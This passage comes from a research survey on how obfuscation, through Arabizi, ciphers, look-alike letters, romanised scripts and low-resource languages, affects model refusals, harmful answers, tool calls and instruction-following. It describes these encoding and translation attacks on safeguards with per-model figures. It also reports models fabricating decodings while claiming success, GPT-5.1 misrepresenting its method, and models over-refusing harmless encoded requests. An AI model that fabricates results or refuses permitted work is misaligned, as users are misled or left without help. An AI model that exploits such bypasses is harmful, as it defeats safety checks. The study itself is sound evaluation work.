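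The models behind these averages differed widely. Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-2-2B gave no on-topic answers to rewritten requests. Gemma-3-27B, the largest model, refused 74% of Arabizi requests and gave specific harmful content in response to 4.0%, both the highest rates of any model. It understood more of the requests, which gave it more opportunities both to refuse and to help, so results from small models may not apply to larger ones.

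The main experiment cut replies off after 96 tokens, so it could have missed harmful details that came later. Bin Safi checked this by letting five of the models write up to 256 tokens in reply to 750 rewritten requests. Specific harmful content appeared in 11 replies, or 1.5%. Replies to rewritten requests were also harder to assess automatically. Two automated judges agreed on whether a reply engaged with the request in 95% of Arabic cases, but only 77% of Arabizi cases.

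### Recovering the meaning only slightly increases refusal

If misreading alone explained why models fail to refuse, they should refuse the rewritten requests whose meaning they can identify. Bin Safi tested this in the 12 combinations of model and rewriting that had valid multiple-choice results. A request counted as recovered if the model chose the right meaning in at least three of the four answer positions, which would happen about 5% of the time by random guessing.

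Models refused 18.0% of the 440 requests they recovered and 8.1% of the 160 they did not. With model and script held constant, the odds of refusal were about 2.4 times as high for recovered requests, so comprehension seems to make refusal more likely. But the same models refused between 84% and 99% of requests in ordinary writing, far more than the 18.0% of recovered requests, so failure on the recovery test cannot explain most of the missing refusals.

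The requests that remain readable after rewriting are not a random sample, which weakens the comparison. They may have more familiar wording or a more obvious topic, and either could affect refusal directly. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) describes this problem in tests that translated parts of a request, and treats results from understood requests as only a check on the main analysis. In those tests, counting only understood requests changed a 5.3-point effect on refusal to 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. In an earlier pilot, it roughly halved an effect on unsafe answers, from 7.2 points to 3.8. The bias can evidently go either way, so Bin Safi's 18.0% and 8.1% are better read as an association than as the effect of understanding a request.

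### Why an earlier study found more harm

These results seem to conflict with *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which found that harmful and irrelevant answers were both more common in low-resource languages. The researchers translated harmful requests into nine high-resource languages and nine low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu, and gave them to GPT-4. A translation program put the replies into English, and GPT-4 then judged each reply as harmful, harmless or irrelevant.

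In the high-resource languages, at most 2% of replies were harmful and at least 98% were relevant. In the low-resource languages, 25% to 38% of replies were harmful and 65% to 82% were relevant. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2024) also found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

The requests themselves are unlikely to explain the conflict, since Shen and colleagues and Bin Safi drew them from the same 2023 collection. The scoring explains part of it. Shen and colleagues left irrelevant replies out of the harmful rate:

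harmful rate = harmful replies ÷ (harmful replies + refusals)

This rate rises when off-topic text replaces refusals, even if the number of harmful answers stays the same. In Bin Safi's results, if every on-topic reply counts as harmful, the rate is 5.7% for Arabic (5.6 ÷ 98.8) and 16.4% for Arabizi (5.0 ÷ 30.4). It nearly triples even though on-topic replies are slightly rarer in Arabizi.

Shen and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama-2-chat, in five languages of each type. Its harmful rate rose from 35.6% in high-resource languages to 57.0% in low-resource ones. Multiplying the harmful rate by the share of relevant replies gives harmful answers as a share of all replies, and on that measure the two models moved in opposite directions:

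| Model and languages | Refused | Harmful | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, high-resource | 99% | 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-4, low-resource | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| Llama-2-chat, high-resource | 58% | 32% | 9% |
| Llama-2-chat, low-resource | 16% | 21% | 63% |

Llama-2-chat's apparent rise in harm came from the formula used to measure it. In low-resource languages, fewer of its replies were harmful and most were irrelevant, much like those of the small models in the 2026 studies. GPT-4's rise in harm remains however it is counted.

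GPT-4's 22% probably overstates how much usable harmful help it gave. The judge was told to label a reply harmful if it engaged with the request on topic, so even a harmless remark on the subject would have counted. In Bin Safi's audit, only about a fifth of on-topic replies contained specific harmful content. If the same proportion applied to GPT-4, its figure would fall to about 5%, still well above its 1% in high-resource languages. But GPT-4 was much more capable than the models Bin Safi tested, so its on-topic answers may have been useful more often.

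The remaining difference probably lies in the models. GPT-4 understood low-resource languages well enough to give relevant replies about three quarters of the time, while Bin Safi's models either refused or answered on topic for only 30% of Arabizi requests. A model has to understand a good deal of a request before its failure to refuse can do much harm. Translation errors may also have contributed, since a poor translation can make a relevant reply look irrelevant or remove a refusal from it.

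Shen and colleagues also found that, before safety training, Llama-2 had nearly the same harmful rate in both groups of languages (77.4% and 80.4%). The large gap appeared only in the chat version, whose training had reduced harm much more in high-resource languages. Adding safety examples in all the languages lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in high-resource languages and about 10 in low-resource ones.

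Training with a reward model, a program that scores the main model's replies to guide its learning, worked even less well. The reward model picked the better of two replies 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% of the time, no better than chance, in low-resource ones. Shen and colleagues suggest the underlying problem is too little pretraining text in these languages. These harmful rates also leave out irrelevant replies, which made up most of the original model's output, so the size of the changes is uncertain.

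### Newer models split in the same way

Models also differed within a single 2026 study that used one scoring method. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested assistants that could fetch a web page and use it to answer harmful requests. In four lower-resource languages, average harm in replies that followed a fetched page fell from 64.3% to 52.7% for four small models but rose from 46.5% to 60.7% for four commercial ones.

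The small models also understood less of the requests. Asked to summarise the harmful goal in English, they succeeded between 10% and 48% of the time, depending on the language, while the larger open models and the commercial ones succeeded between 60% and 95% of the time. An automated audit found that the small models' unusable or misdirected answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0% of replies while refusals stayed near 25%, so their lower harm came from failed answers rather than more refusals.

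Reading ability does not fully explain how often models give harmful answers, however. The commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer harmful answers in Lao and Haitian Creole than in English, but more in Chinese and Hindi. The fetched pages also supported the harmful tasks, which probably made harmful answers more common than in ordinary chat.

In *SpeechJBB*, mixed-language speech led to more harmful answers and more misunderstanding, with off-target replies to harmless requests rising from 4.6% to 16.7%. Poorer comprehension alone should have reduced harmful answers, so something must also have weakened refusal.

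*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of recent models. It tests harmful requests in English and several African languages. Some requests are direct translations, and others refer to local places and institutions. A reply counts as "deflected" if it neither refuses nor gives substantive harmful help, and such replies usually miss the point of the request. Each cell gives the percentage in English, then the average across six African languages.

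| Model | Refused | Harmful | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 78.1 → 62.7 | 15.8 → 17.2 | 6.1 → 20.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0 → 43.4 | 13.9 → 32.6 | 5.0 → 24.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 → 83.1 | 5.8 → 9.3 | 3.5 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 → 53.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 | 21.9 → 44.0 |
| Grok 4 | 72.1 → 78.7 | 23.1 → 9.0 | 4.8 → 12.3 |

On average, deflections replaced about nine tenths of the lost refusals. But Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate fell by 38 points, and harmful answers replaced almost as many of those refusals as deflections did, while deflections replaced nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lost refusals. Grok 4 refused slightly more often in African languages and gave far fewer harmful answers.

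Akinode and colleagues included the harmless requests that Maddula's study lacked. Claude Haiku 4.5 deflected 12% of these in English and 46% in Igbo, Chichewa and Yorùbá, so a large part of the deflection reflects general difficulty with the language. They also mixed English into some of the harmful requests to make them easier to read. Deflections became rarer, and the average rate of harmful answers fell by 1 to 8 points in all six models they compared. At least in these cases, better comprehension led mainly to refusals.

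Whether a reply is classed as harmful or as a misunderstanding still depends on who labels it. For a sample of replies in African languages, the automated judge matched the majority view of native speakers only 65% of the time. Native speakers labelled 26% of GPT-5.2's replies in the sample as harmful, while the judge labelled 9% as harmful across the full benchmark. The two figures cover different selections of requests. Agreement was lowest in Amharic (57%), where native speakers also found the most deflections (63% of replies).

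## How well models follow instructions they only partly understand

A model that struggles to read a message can refuse a harmless request because the text looks suspicious, or start acting on a harmful request before it has worked out what the user wants. A test needs harmless requests to detect the first mistake, and it may miss the second if it checks only the final answer. Hard-to-read text may also lead a model to ignore other instructions, such as a developer's safety rule or a required answer format.

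### Refusing harmless requests because they look odd

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. Akinode and colleagues quote one pair from the set, in which the harmful request is for a guide to cheating in online exams and the harmless one is for a guide to getting an edge in them. Because the topics match, a model that refuses only the harmful request is probably responding to the harm rather than the topic.

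The *harm gap* is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones. It is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often, such as one that refuses everything or nothing.

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap in plaintext, then again after replacing some Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same. They also told the model how the text was encoded. Each cell gives the plaintext figure, then the figure with look-alike letters.

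| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 → 0.99 | 0.10 → 0.99 | +0.82 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.11 → 0.30 | +0.81 → +0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.16 → 0.48 | +0.79 → +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 → 0.91 | 0.01 → 0.63 | +0.37 → +0.28 |

In plaintext, Llama and Qwen separate harmful from harmless requests about equally well. Both refuse 92% of harmful requests, while Llama refuses 10% of harmless ones and Qwen refuses 11%, so their gaps are 82 and 81 percentage points. With look-alike letters, Llama refuses 99% of both kinds, so its gap falls to zero. Qwen's refusal rate for harmless requests also rises, to 30%, but it still refuses 91% of harmful ones, a gap of 61 points.

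When requests were encoded, Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 63%, and its harm gap, if anything, shrank. A test with only harmful requests would miss the rise in harmless refusals and make Mistral look much safer with the encoding than without it. It would also rank Llama as the safest of the four models on encoded text, with the others close behind.

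When asked to decode the look-alike text, the models succeeded on 88% to 98% of the harmful requests. They did about as well on the harmless ones, except for Tülu 3, which decoded 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones. Llama could therefore read most of the harmless requests it refused, so poor reading does not explain these refusals.

The grading model counted a reply as "refused" if it declined the request, only repeated it, or had nothing to do with it. Llama's 99% refusal rate therefore means it almost never engaged with an encoded request, not that it always declined. Leaving out the replies that repeated the encoded text changed Llama's gap by only 0.002.

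Llama's result also depends on the encoding. Llama, Qwen and Tülu 3 can all decode the decorative alphabet perfectly, but Llama refused 59% of harmful requests written in it and 41% of harmless ones, a gap of +0.18. Qwen's gap was +0.77, close to its plaintext level. Tülu 3's was +0.38, but for a different reason than before. It refused only 44% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones. Even when models can read the text, its unusual appearance can make one refuse many harmless requests and another fail to refuse many harmful ones.

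### Separating the announcement from the characters

An encoded request in these tests differed from plaintext in two ways: it had altered characters, and it came with an announcement that the text was encoded. Either could cause refusals. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues added a *template-only condition*, in which the same announcement surrounds text that has not been encoded. This splits the loss in the harm gap into two parts:

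loss from the announcement = plaintext gap − template-only gap

loss from the characters = template-only gap − encoded gap

The results come from a separate run, so the gaps differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Plaintext gap | Template-only gap | Encoded gap | Loss from announcement | Loss from characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
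| Tülu 3 8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

Most of Llama's loss came from the announcement, which raised its refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83% even though the requests were still in plain English. Almost all of Qwen's loss came from the altered characters. Without the template-only condition, both losses would have looked like effects of the encoding.

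Tülu 3 and this version of Llama share the same pretrained base, but announcing that the text was encoded lowered Tülu 3's performance less than half as much as Llama's. Post-training therefore probably has a large influence on how a model reacts to such an announcement.

The conditions do not fully separate the effect of the template from the effect of the altered characters. In the template-only condition, the announcement is false because the text is fully readable, and a model might treat that mismatch as a sign of a trick. There was also no condition with altered characters and no announcement. Models receive such input when someone innocently pastes look-alike letters from a website, so these refusal rates may not apply to those users.

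### Training improved both gaps but did not close the distance

The developers of Tülu 3 released a version of the model from each stage of its training, so Zhang and colleagues could track how the harm gap changed. The model was trained first to imitate example replies, then on comparisons between better and worse replies, and finally on tasks with checkable answers.

| | After example replies | After comparisons | After checkable tasks |
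|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext: harmful refused | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plaintext: harmless refused | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plaintext gap | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Look-alikes: harmful refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Look-alikes: harmless refused | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Look-alike gap | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.46 |
| Difference between the gaps | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

From the first stage to the last, the plaintext gap grew by 0.25 and the look-alike gap by 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38). Both grew because the model refused fewer harmless requests. The training data included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the benefit seems to have carried over to encoded text. But at the end, the look-alike gap was still 0.34 below the plaintext gap, almost the same as at the start.

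Learning from comparisons mainly improved the gap in plaintext, while the last training stage mainly improved the gap with look-alike letters. The test used 100 requests of each kind and one training recipe, so this pattern could be specific to Tülu 3.

A test with only harmful requests would not have shown the improvement. Refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which would normally count as worse, though the change is too small to distinguish from chance.

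### Calling a tool before understanding the request

Many assistants can use other software, for example to fetch a web page, by sending it a structured message known as a *tool call*. An assistant decides whether to make the call before it gives its final answer, so it can act on a harmful request even if it later declines to help.

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that supported the harmful task. The models had to decide whether to fetch the page before seeing any of it. Their *system prompt*, a developer's standing instructions to a model, was in English and told them to consider whether the request was appropriate and safe. The researchers then translated the request and left everything else unchanged.

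On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the six other languages. The average increased in every model, but by very different amounts. These are the percentages of harmful requests that led to a tool call:

| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, 3–14 billion parameters | 61.7 | 75.6 | 92.1 |
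| Two open models, 27–31 billion parameters | 33.1 | 41.0 | 39.9 |
| Four commercial models | 39.1 | 43.7 | 70.9 |

Nawal and colleagues tested whether the models simply use tools more often when a request is not in English by replacing each harmful request with a harmless one to summarise the page. In the commercial models, harmful calls rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, while harmless calls stayed near 95%. The difference between the two rates, a kind of harm gap for tool calls, fell from 56.5 to 22.0 percentage points.

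The small open models lost this distinction almost completely. In Igbo, they fetched the page for 92.2% of harmful requests and 93.7% of harmless ones. They could summarise only about a tenth of the harmful Igbo requests, so most of these fetches cannot have followed a judgement about safety. A web address looks the same in every language, and it may be enough to prompt a fetch when a model cannot read the rest of the message.

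Failure to understand does not explain all the extra calls, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash fetched the page for 39.5% of harmful requests in English and for every one in Lao and Haitian Creole, although it could summarise at least 97% of them in each language. Partial comprehension also does not always lead to more harmful calls. Gemma-4-31B understood only about half of the Igbo requests but fetched the page for 36.3% of them, close to its 34.1% in English.

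Nawal and colleagues also removed the web address and told the four commercial models to consult the web themselves. Harmful requests led to a web call 14.9% of the time in English and between 23.9% and 57.9% of the time in the other languages, with the highest rate in Igbo. In 46.0% of the Igbo cases, the model wrote at least one address aimed at the harmful task. This is closer to the central worry about partial comprehension, because the model must have understood enough of the topic to pursue the request but did not stop.

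The effect of language also depends on the type of harm. Across all ten models, requests involving harassment or bullying led to a call 8.2% of the time in English and 67.1% in Igbo. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text already led to a call 88.2% of the time in English, so that rate had little room to rise.

Poor translations could have caused some of the increase by making harmful requests sound innocent. But when the researchers kept only the 202 Igbo requests that three automated judges accepted as faithful, the ten-model increase was still 23.3 points, compared with 27.5 for the full set. Native speakers did not check the translations, so subtler changes in tone may remain.

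Unfamiliar spelling had a large effect even in languages that the models knew well. When requests used romanised Hindi instead of Devanagari, the commercial models' harmful tool calls rose from 43.4% to 69.7%. For Chinese in Latin letters, they rose from 43.9% to 74.4%. The harmless control covered only the usual scripts, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from worse judgement and how much from a general increase in tool use.

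Translating the Igbo requests back into English before giving them to the models reduced harmful calls from 73.3% to 50.0%, compared with 39.1% for the original English requests. Removing the Igbo therefore eliminated about two thirds of the increase. The rest may come from changes in wording that remained after both translations.

A model can still refuse after making a tool call and reading the page, so the call is not itself a harmful answer. But a developer cannot rely on that refusal if the tool acts immediately, for example by sending a message or making a payment.

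### Comprehension and helpfulness in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) compared comprehension with helpfulness in ordinary chat. It used 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of 120 replies from each of six models. They judged separately whether each reply was harmful, was helpful, and showed that the model had understood the request. A reply counted as helpful if it dealt substantively with the request, even if its content was harmful.

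In Yoruba, models that understood more requests also gave more helpful replies (r = 0.81). The correlation was only 0.20 in English and 0.15 in Pidgin, where the models generally understood more. Anyanwu and colleagues conclude that poor comprehension, more than safety policy, keeps models from engaging with Yoruba requests.

That conclusion is plausible, but the correlation supports it only weakly. With only six models, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0 to 0.98. The two scores also overlap by definition, because an off-topic reply counts as both unhelpful and uncomprehending.

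The results for individual models are more informative. Each cell gives the percentage in English, then in Yoruba.

| Model | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 → 55 | 13 → 6 | 98 → 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 → 1 | 18 → 41 | 50 → 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 → 0 | 16 → 31 | 74 → 31 |
| Aya 101 | 5 → 0 | 60 → 25 | 68 → 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 → 0 | 34 → 11 | 82 → 8 |
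| Qwen3 32B | 34 → 1 | 13 → 1 | 99 → 8 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly all the Yoruba requests and still refused more than half of them. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B understood and refused almost none of the requests, and gave fewer harmful replies than in English. Only GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B gave more harmful replies than in English. They showed understanding of 72% and 31% of the requests, respectively.

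This pattern is roughly what we would expect if safeguards were weakest at partial comprehension. But Aya 101 understood about as much Yoruba as Llama 3.3 70B, and its rate of harmful replies was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Aya had given harmful replies to 60% of the English requests, so its rate had much more room to fall when it understood requests poorly. The models also differ in size, training data and safety training, any of which could explain the pattern.

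Comprehension scores based on replies to harmful requests can understate how well a model reads if it refuses often. GPT-4o mini surely reads English better than Yoruba, yet it scored 50% in English and 72% in Yoruba. It refused 47% of the English requests, and the annotators probably saw no sign of understanding in many of those refusals.

Models that understood more of the Pidgin requests gave fewer harmful replies (r = −0.76), whereas in Yoruba the correlation between understanding and harmful replies was weakly positive (0.25). Qwen3 32B was an exception in Pidgin. It understood 87% of the requests, but its harmful replies rose from 13% in English to 28% in Pidgin. Pidgin may be close enough to English for the model to help, but different enough to weaken its refusals.

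### Safety instructions in the system prompt

In the tool-call experiments, the models already had a safety rule in the system prompt, and harmful calls still rose when the request was in another language. Nawal and colleagues tried stronger wording on the four small open models, adding a general safety warning to the system prompt and a sentence to the tool's description forbidding its use for harmful material. Together, the additions reduced harmful calls from 67.7% to 55.8%. The warning alone had mixed effects and raised calls by Qwen-2.5-3B from 67.2% to 82.4%. This test did not compare languages, but it suggests that small models follow such rules unreliably to begin with.

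Another possibility is that a model pays less attention to English instructions when the user writes in a different language. Nawal and colleagues therefore translated the system prompt and tool description to match the request. The commercial models then made even more harmful calls:

| Language of the request | English instructions | Translated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 41.7% | 47.5% |
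| Hindi | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Igbo | 52.7% | 64.9% |
| Swahili | 41.7% | 52.9% |

The mismatch between languages therefore does not seem to cause the problem. The models may follow a safety rule better in English, which dominates most safety training. The comparison used only harmful requests, so the translated instructions could also have increased tool use in general. Still, this comparison gives developers no reason to expect a safety instruction to work better when translated.

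An older result for ordinary instructions is consistent with this. *MaXIFE* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long out of date, followed instructions in low-resource languages better when the question and instructions were in English. Using English made little difference for French and Italian, which the model already handled well.

A model's average score can hide its failure to follow an important rule. *Imperative Interference* (2026) tested 22 instructions in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish, all languages with plenty of training text. Claude Haiku's average score fell only from 0.853 in English to 0.783 in Mandarin, but it followed the "commit-restrictions" rule perfectly in English and never in Mandarin. Moving from English to Spanish lowered Haiku's average and raised Mistral's. A developer who depends on a particular safety rule therefore has to test it in each language with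 each model.

### Format rules

Format rules, such as a request for a single sentence or for an answer that avoids a certain word, are useful for studying instruction-following because a program can check them. A model that can read the rule but not the rest of the message may still obey the rule.

In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) separately varied the language of the instruction, the text to be processed and the answer. They used English, Spanish and Chinese, so their results show what happens when models can read everything well. Across 20 models, compliance with format rules was 91.0% when the instruction, text and answer shared a language, 89.1% when only the text was in a different language, and 86.0% when only the answer had to be in a different language. A much larger drop on text in a cipher or a low-resource language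 would therefore suggest a cause other than switching languages.

Models often broke a rule even when the text was readable and they understood it. In one task, Zhan and colleagues gave the models a notice containing several corrections, such as a deadline that had moved twice, and asked for the final value in a set format. The models got the value right 93.7% of the time but followed the format rule only 79.6% of the time. Breaking a format rule is therefore poor evidence that a model misread the text.

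Obeying the rule is equally poor evidence that the model has understood. In their summary test, Nawal and colleagues instructed the small open models in English to answer in JSON, a common format for structured data. In every language, at least 90% of the answers contained a summary that a program could extract. But in Igbo, only about a tenth of these summaries described the right request. A system that checks only the output's format would accept nearly all of them.

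Compliance falls further when the whole prompt is in a language the model understands poorly. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) tested more than 20 models in 30 languages and reported 75% to 85% accuracy on instructions in languages such as German and Chinese, but 50% to 60% in Yoruba and Nepali. Models were also 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to follow an individual instruction than every instruction in a prompt. A model may therefore follow most of the instructions in a prompt but miss a safety rule among them.

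A model can apparently read the important parts of a request correctly and still go wrong later. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) split maths problems into stages and found that models with less training text in a language did worse at picking out the numbers, at the intermediate calculations and at the final answer. The link with the amount of training text was more than twice as strong for the final answer as for picking out the numbers. Models also had to mark the final answer in a fixed way, which they did in 94.5% of cases in German and 77.1% in Marathi.

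Some instructions fail even when the model can read everything. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 30 maths problems in English and asked it to reason in another language. The model never reasoned in Chinese, Spanish, French or Arabic when asked, and it reasoned in Russian only 4.2% of the time. Because the instruction alone did not work, the researchers then used training on complete solutions in the requested language.

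Tool use has a similar problem. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) describes models that choose the correct tool but fill in its details in the wrong language. For example, a model might understand a Hindi request for the weather in Delhi but send the city's name in Hindi to a service that accepts only English. Training on correct examples fixed a large share of these errors. In a safety test, such a failed call could be mistaken for caution because nothing harmful happens, even though the model tried to act.

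Researchers sometimes exclude models that cannot keep to the required format. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) left two Llama models out of its comparison of higher- and lower-resource languages because they often broke the task format or gave invalid answers in the lower-resource ones. This is reasonable in a study of diversity, but in a safety study it would remove the models that struggle most with the input and make partial comprehension look less disruptive than it is.

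## Honesty about what was and was not decoded

A model that cannot read a message can still handle it well by saying so. The user can then resend the message in ordinary writing, and nobody acts on a wrong reading.

### Four ways to reply to text that is hard to read

Suppose a user sends "How are you?" in a cipher. These replies differ in what the model can read and what it tells the user:

| Behaviour | Can the model read the text? | Example reply |
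|---|---|---|
| Admitting failure | No, or only partly | "I can't decode this message." |
| Misreading silently | No, or only partly | "I'm an AI assistant." |
| Announcing a false decoding | No, or only partly | "I decoded your message. It says: The bus is late." |
| Falsely claiming not to understand | Yes | "I can't decode this message." |

When a model silently misreads a message as "Who are you?" and answers that question, the user has to work out from the answer what went wrong. Falsely announcing that the decoding succeeded is worse in one respect, because it discourages the user from checking. An honest admission of not understanding can be worded exactly like a false one, so telling them apart requires testing what the model can read.

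A model that understands only part of a message can say what it did and did not understand, which is better than just admitting that its understanding is incomplete. For example, it could report that the text looks like a question addressed to the reader and that it could not make out the first word.

Published results often count these behaviours together. Maddula used the label "comprehension failure" both for replies that answered a different task and for replies in which the model said it could not decode the text. The 984 Base64 replies with this label could include many honest admissions or very few.

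### Decodings that models made up

Maddula also read the replies and found that models frequently said they had decoded a Base64 request, then carried out a harmless task that was not in it. Mistral 7B answered a request about cracking Wi-Fi with instructions for folding a paper aeroplane, and one about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Gemma 3 4B answered a request about manufacturing chemicals with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party. There is no count of these replies, so it is unclear how common the behaviour is.

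Both models were told to keep their replies to 75 words, which may have contributed to the problem by leaving little room to work through a decoding. But Llama 3.2 3B had no such limit and still misread 92% of the Base64 requests, so the limit probably explains only part of it.

In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) examined false decodings more closely. They wrote 262 fictional private records, such as medical notes and bank details, and encoded each with nine ciphers. Each of 18 models saw three worked examples of a cipher and then tried to decode a new text. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decoded 45% of the texts exactly. These models are now old, but their mistakes are still informative.

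Some answers had almost nothing to do with the text. "Ledia, an American, resides in Los Angeles" became "Welcome, once more, securely within." Others were much more believable. A police record for John, a sergeant in the homicide department, became a record for John, a manager in the finance department, with the correct ID number.

Li and colleagues sorted the errors of six models by type. The table shows part of the results for DeepSeek-V3, an open model. The last three columns are percentages of its errors, which do not add up to 100 because the table leaves out some error types.

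| Cipher | Texts exactly right | Only a name wrong | Plausible invented details | Little resemblance to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter shift | 32% | 56% | 16% | 12% |
| Reversed alphabet | 15% | 38% | 7% | 41% |
| Vigenère | 1% | 21% | 3% | 74% |

In all six models, unrelated answers made up a larger share of the errors on the Vigenère cipher than on the letter shift. Errors on the letter shift, the easier cipher, were less frequent but harder to notice, because a wrong name in an otherwise correct record looks like any other name. Plausible invented details followed no consistent pattern. They were most common on the letter shift for DeepSeek-V3, but made up less than 1% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on that cipher.

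The believable errors probably occur because models decode partly by predicting likely words. To test this, Li and colleagues took the 40 most predictable texts and added irregular spelling and punctuation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because only an exact match counted and irregular text is easier to get slightly wrong.

*CipherBank* cannot show how often models would report that they could not decode a text. Its prompt required the decoded text in a fixed format and offered no way to abstain, so a model that followed the instructions had to give an answer.

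The character-similarity score can be higher for an invented decoding than for an honest admission of failure. The record that wrongly described John as a finance manager has a similarity of about 0.79 to the correct text, while the reply "I cannot decode this text." could not score above 0.36 because it is much shorter than the correct text. Character similarity is useful for measuring partial reading, but training a model to maximise it would favour convincing fabrications over honest admissions.

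### Guessing English

A newer model, GPT-5.1, also produced false decodings on a harder task. To confirm that the model could not undo the letter substitution, *Rashid* asked it to guess the underlying language and cipher type, then decipher the text and translate it into English. The test used 150 texts in Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish.

GPT-5.1 often identified Polish correctly but kept guessing English for the other four languages, though it occasionally guessed others, such as Nepali or German for Hindi. When the text was not in Latin letters, the model explained the script as a code for English words or letters. Its "deciphered" texts were close to random, even when it had guessed the right language.

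GPT-5.1 often did not decipher the text. Instead, it took the English meanings from a short dictionary of enciphered words in the prompt, translated them into whichever language it had guessed, and presented the result as the deciphered original. This misrepresented both the method and the content, and a user who saw only the final text could not have detected it.

The researchers asked for a guess, so naming the wrong language is an error and not a sign of dishonesty. English is a reasonable first guess for text from the Internet, but much less so for text in an Indian script. It would be a better test of honesty to ask the model how confident it was, or to let it answer that it didn't know the language.

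Fluency was also a poor guide to accuracy in the main translation tests. The dictionaries and other materials mainly reduced errors of meaning, but made GPT-5.1's English only slightly more fluent.

This matters for speakers of low-resource languages, who may receive a smooth translation with no sign that the model guessed half of it. *Calibration*, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, would be a useful safeguard. A calibrated translator that reported 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time, and it would report less confidence in languages it read poorly. *Rashid* measured translation quality but left open whether GPT-5.1's confidence fell along with it.

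### Why a model that must answer invents a decoding

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models invent answers because of how developers train and test them. One of their examples uses encryption.

A model might be trained on text full of requests to decrypt a message, each followed by the correct answer. If the encryption is secure, nobody without the key can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so the model can learn what the answers look like but not which answer belongs to which request. It also learns that an answer always follows, so when given a new encrypted message, it produces something that looks like an answer but is almost always wrong.

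Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often such a model must be wrong:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The misclassification rate comes from a separate, easier task, which uses the model's own probabilities to sort correct answers from random wrong ones in an equal mix. If those probabilities don't distinguish the two, about half the answers are misclassified, so the first term is close to 1. Each question has two valid answers, the correct decryption and "I don't know". The last term, δ, is a simple measure of poor calibration that compares how often the model's output and the training text contain answers to which the model gives a high probability.

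Suppose there are 1,001 possible messages, so each question has 1,000 wrong answers. If the model misclassifies 49.5% of the mix and δ is 0.05, its error rate must be at least 0.99 − 0.002 − 0.05, or about 94%.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, so invention is not inevitable. But its output would look nothing like the training text, and in this example δ would be 1, its maximum. Pretraining rewards a close match to the training text, which pushes δ towards zero and the model towards answering. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but it can also harm calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

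Secure encryption is an extreme case, because with an ordinary cipher or a low-resource language a model can often recognise that one reading fits better than another. As the model gets better at this, its misclassification rate falls, and so does the minimum error rate set by the bound. But the bound cannot predict how often a model will invent the rest of a message it only partly understands.

### A worked example of guessing and abstaining

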